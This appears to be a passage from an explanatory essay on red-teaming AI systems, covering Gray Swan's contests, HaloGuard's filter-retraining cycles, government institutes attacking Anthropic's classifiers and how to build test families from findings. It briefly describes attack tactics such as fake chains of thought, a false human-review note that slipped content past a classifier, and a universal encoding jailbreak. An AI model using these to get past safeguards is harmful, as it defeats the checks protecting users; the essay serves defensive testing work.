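Contestants also used fake chains of thought, the tactic that OpenAI's team had not seen until GPT‑Red found it. Nearly 14,000 entries included it, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Their paper came out four months before OpenAI announced GPT‑Red. This shows that people could find the tactic without GPT‑Red's help, though it doesn't settle who found it first.

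Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. The rules require a person to operate each agent being tested, and participants can be banned for ignoring an agent's misbehaviour. The new scenarios keep the contest from testing only familiar tricks, but Gray Swan, not the contestants, decides what counts as harm in each one.

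Finding enough human testers is getting harder. The best performer on the original platform, where people tricked chatbots, was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The company has added training and beginners' challenges in response. If it attracts only security specialists, it will lose some of the varied experience that makes human testers useful.

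HaloGuard, a filter that screens prompts before they reach a model, has a faster cycle. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes outside red-teamers spending four days attacking an agent protected by the filter. The developers then spend three days selecting successful attacks and retraining the filter before the next round. Participants earn more for better and more original attacks, and a similarity check removes near-copies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) extends the cycle to a second filter that screens the model's replies. Each successful attack becomes training data for whichever filter should have stopped it.

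A new tactic can therefore go from discovery to training data within a week. However, the contest accepts attacks only in English, including encoded English, although the first filter is supposed to work in 46 languages. Contestants who know how people make threats in Yoruba or Thai cannot use that knowledge. *HaloGuard 1.0* also leaves the most important measurement, whether the filter gets harder to beat from one cycle to the next, for future work.

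### Government testers who keep coming back

Repeated access also helps testers learn how a particular system works. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two government institutes attacked several versions of the company's classifiers before and after release.

Anthropic gave the testers models with no, some and full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. They could also see the classifiers' scores, descriptions of the system's design and a record of known weaknesses. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

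Human red-teamers found that a false note saying a person had reviewed the content could get it past a classifier completely, a weakness Anthropic then fixed. They also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations in a way the classifiers missed. Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking one example.

Anthropic credits the long collaboration with exposing more complex weaknesses than single evaluations can. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not report how many weaknesses the testers found in early and late rounds. The testers also had far more information than an ordinary attacker, and they built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The result is therefore evidence for the value of skilled people with good access and tools, not of manual testing alone.

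### Will automation take over discovery?

The case for automation is strong when someone can state the goal of an attack. OpenAI calls existing red teaming a bottleneck. Automated attackers already beat people by wide margins at such attacks, and they improve with each new model, while the supply of capable volunteers may be shrinking. A model can also read a product's description and propose harms to test, or simulate a thousand bereaved customers overnight.

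Automation would spare people some unpleasant work too. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who are targets of stereotypes tried to make models produce harmful content. They know this harm better than most testers, but the work can hurt them more. The researchers limited each person to one 45-minute session, gave full pay to anyone who stopped early and had a counselling psychologist watch for distress. They note that these protections were feasible mainly because the study was small, so they would be hard to provide in a large weekly programme.

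The case for human red-teamers is that they can judge harms nobody has defined. An automated judge can flag an odd reply, but someone still has to decide whether it is unacceptable, and people affected by the product may have more right to decide than its developer. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws on the automation of content moderation to warn that the way companies automate red teaming could limit how much expertise people develop. If beginners never attack systems themselves, fewer people will be able to tell when an automated attacker is missing something.

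Noticing a problem and deciding that it is a harm are separate tasks, and automation will probably take over much more of the first. People still find tactics that machines miss, as they did in the comparison with Anvil, but a better automated attacker could eliminate that lead. Its skill at finding problems would not give the shop a reason to accept its judgement about how to treat a widow.

A fair test would give people and an automated auditor the same new product, the same number of hours and no list of harms to look for. A separate panel, including ordinary users, would then judge the findings without knowing whether a person or the auditor produced them. If the auditor found nearly everything the panel considered serious, companies could reasonably move most human hours from searching for problems to reviewing findings.

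### From one finding to a family of test cases

Teams disagree on whether people should attack first or last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* starts with automated attacks, then has people look for multi-step attacks that the tools missed. The online course *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* starts with people and bases the automation on what they find. Starting with automation saves expert time on a familiar product, while starting with people makes more sense for a new one, when nobody knows what to automate.

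Either way, one conversation makes a poor test of a general problem. If the shop stores only the conversation about the birthday present, it may end up with a chatbot that stops suggesting gifts whenever it sees the word "died". To turn the finding into a family of cases, the shop could take these steps:

1. Describe the failure in general terms. Here, the chatbot ignored distressing news when it chose what to say next.
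2. Vary the news, the point at which it comes up, the customer's tone and the language. One customer might have lost a job, and another might mention an illness ten messages earlier.
3. Pair each case with a similar one in which the same reply would be fine, such as a husband who is alive and has changed his mind about the present.
4. Write scoring criteria and compare the judge's verdicts with those of several people.
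5. Keep the whole family together, either in the training data or in the held-out test.

The third step is important. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their reply filter on 332 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless reply to the same prompt. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. The filter had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the reply. Further training that included matched replies improved its performance on standard tests.

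The last step prevents a misleading score. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps an original prompt, its variations, its translations and its harmless counterpart together, in either the training data or the test data. If the shop trained on the English version and tested on the Portuguese one, a pass might only reflect the model's training on the same story.

Collecting more attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack repeated.

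Dziemian and colleagues stored 2,679 of the successful attacks from their contest, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. When they reran these attacks, many failed even against the model they had originally worked on. A stored attack may record a lucky attempt, so its later failure is weak evidence of a better defence unless the team measured how often the attack originally worked.

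Machine-made variations can also lose the way people speak. HaloGuard reports that models tend to turn slang and abrupt messages into polished prose when translating them, so the translator needed instructions to preserve the tone. In a trial with Amharic, an automated checker rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that a manual review found accurate. A team without an Amharic speaker could have thrown away nearly all of its good test cases.

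The tester's reaction is the hardest thing to store. A chatbot that cancels the order and cheerfully wishes the widow a wonderful weekend would pass a rule against suggesting gifts for someone who has died. A broader rule against insensitive replies would catch more, but its results would depend on what the judge considers insensitive. The shop should therefore keep the full conversation and the tester's explanation of what was wrong with it. It should also occasionally invite new testers without showing them the stored cases, because testers who have seen those cases are more likely to look for the same problems.
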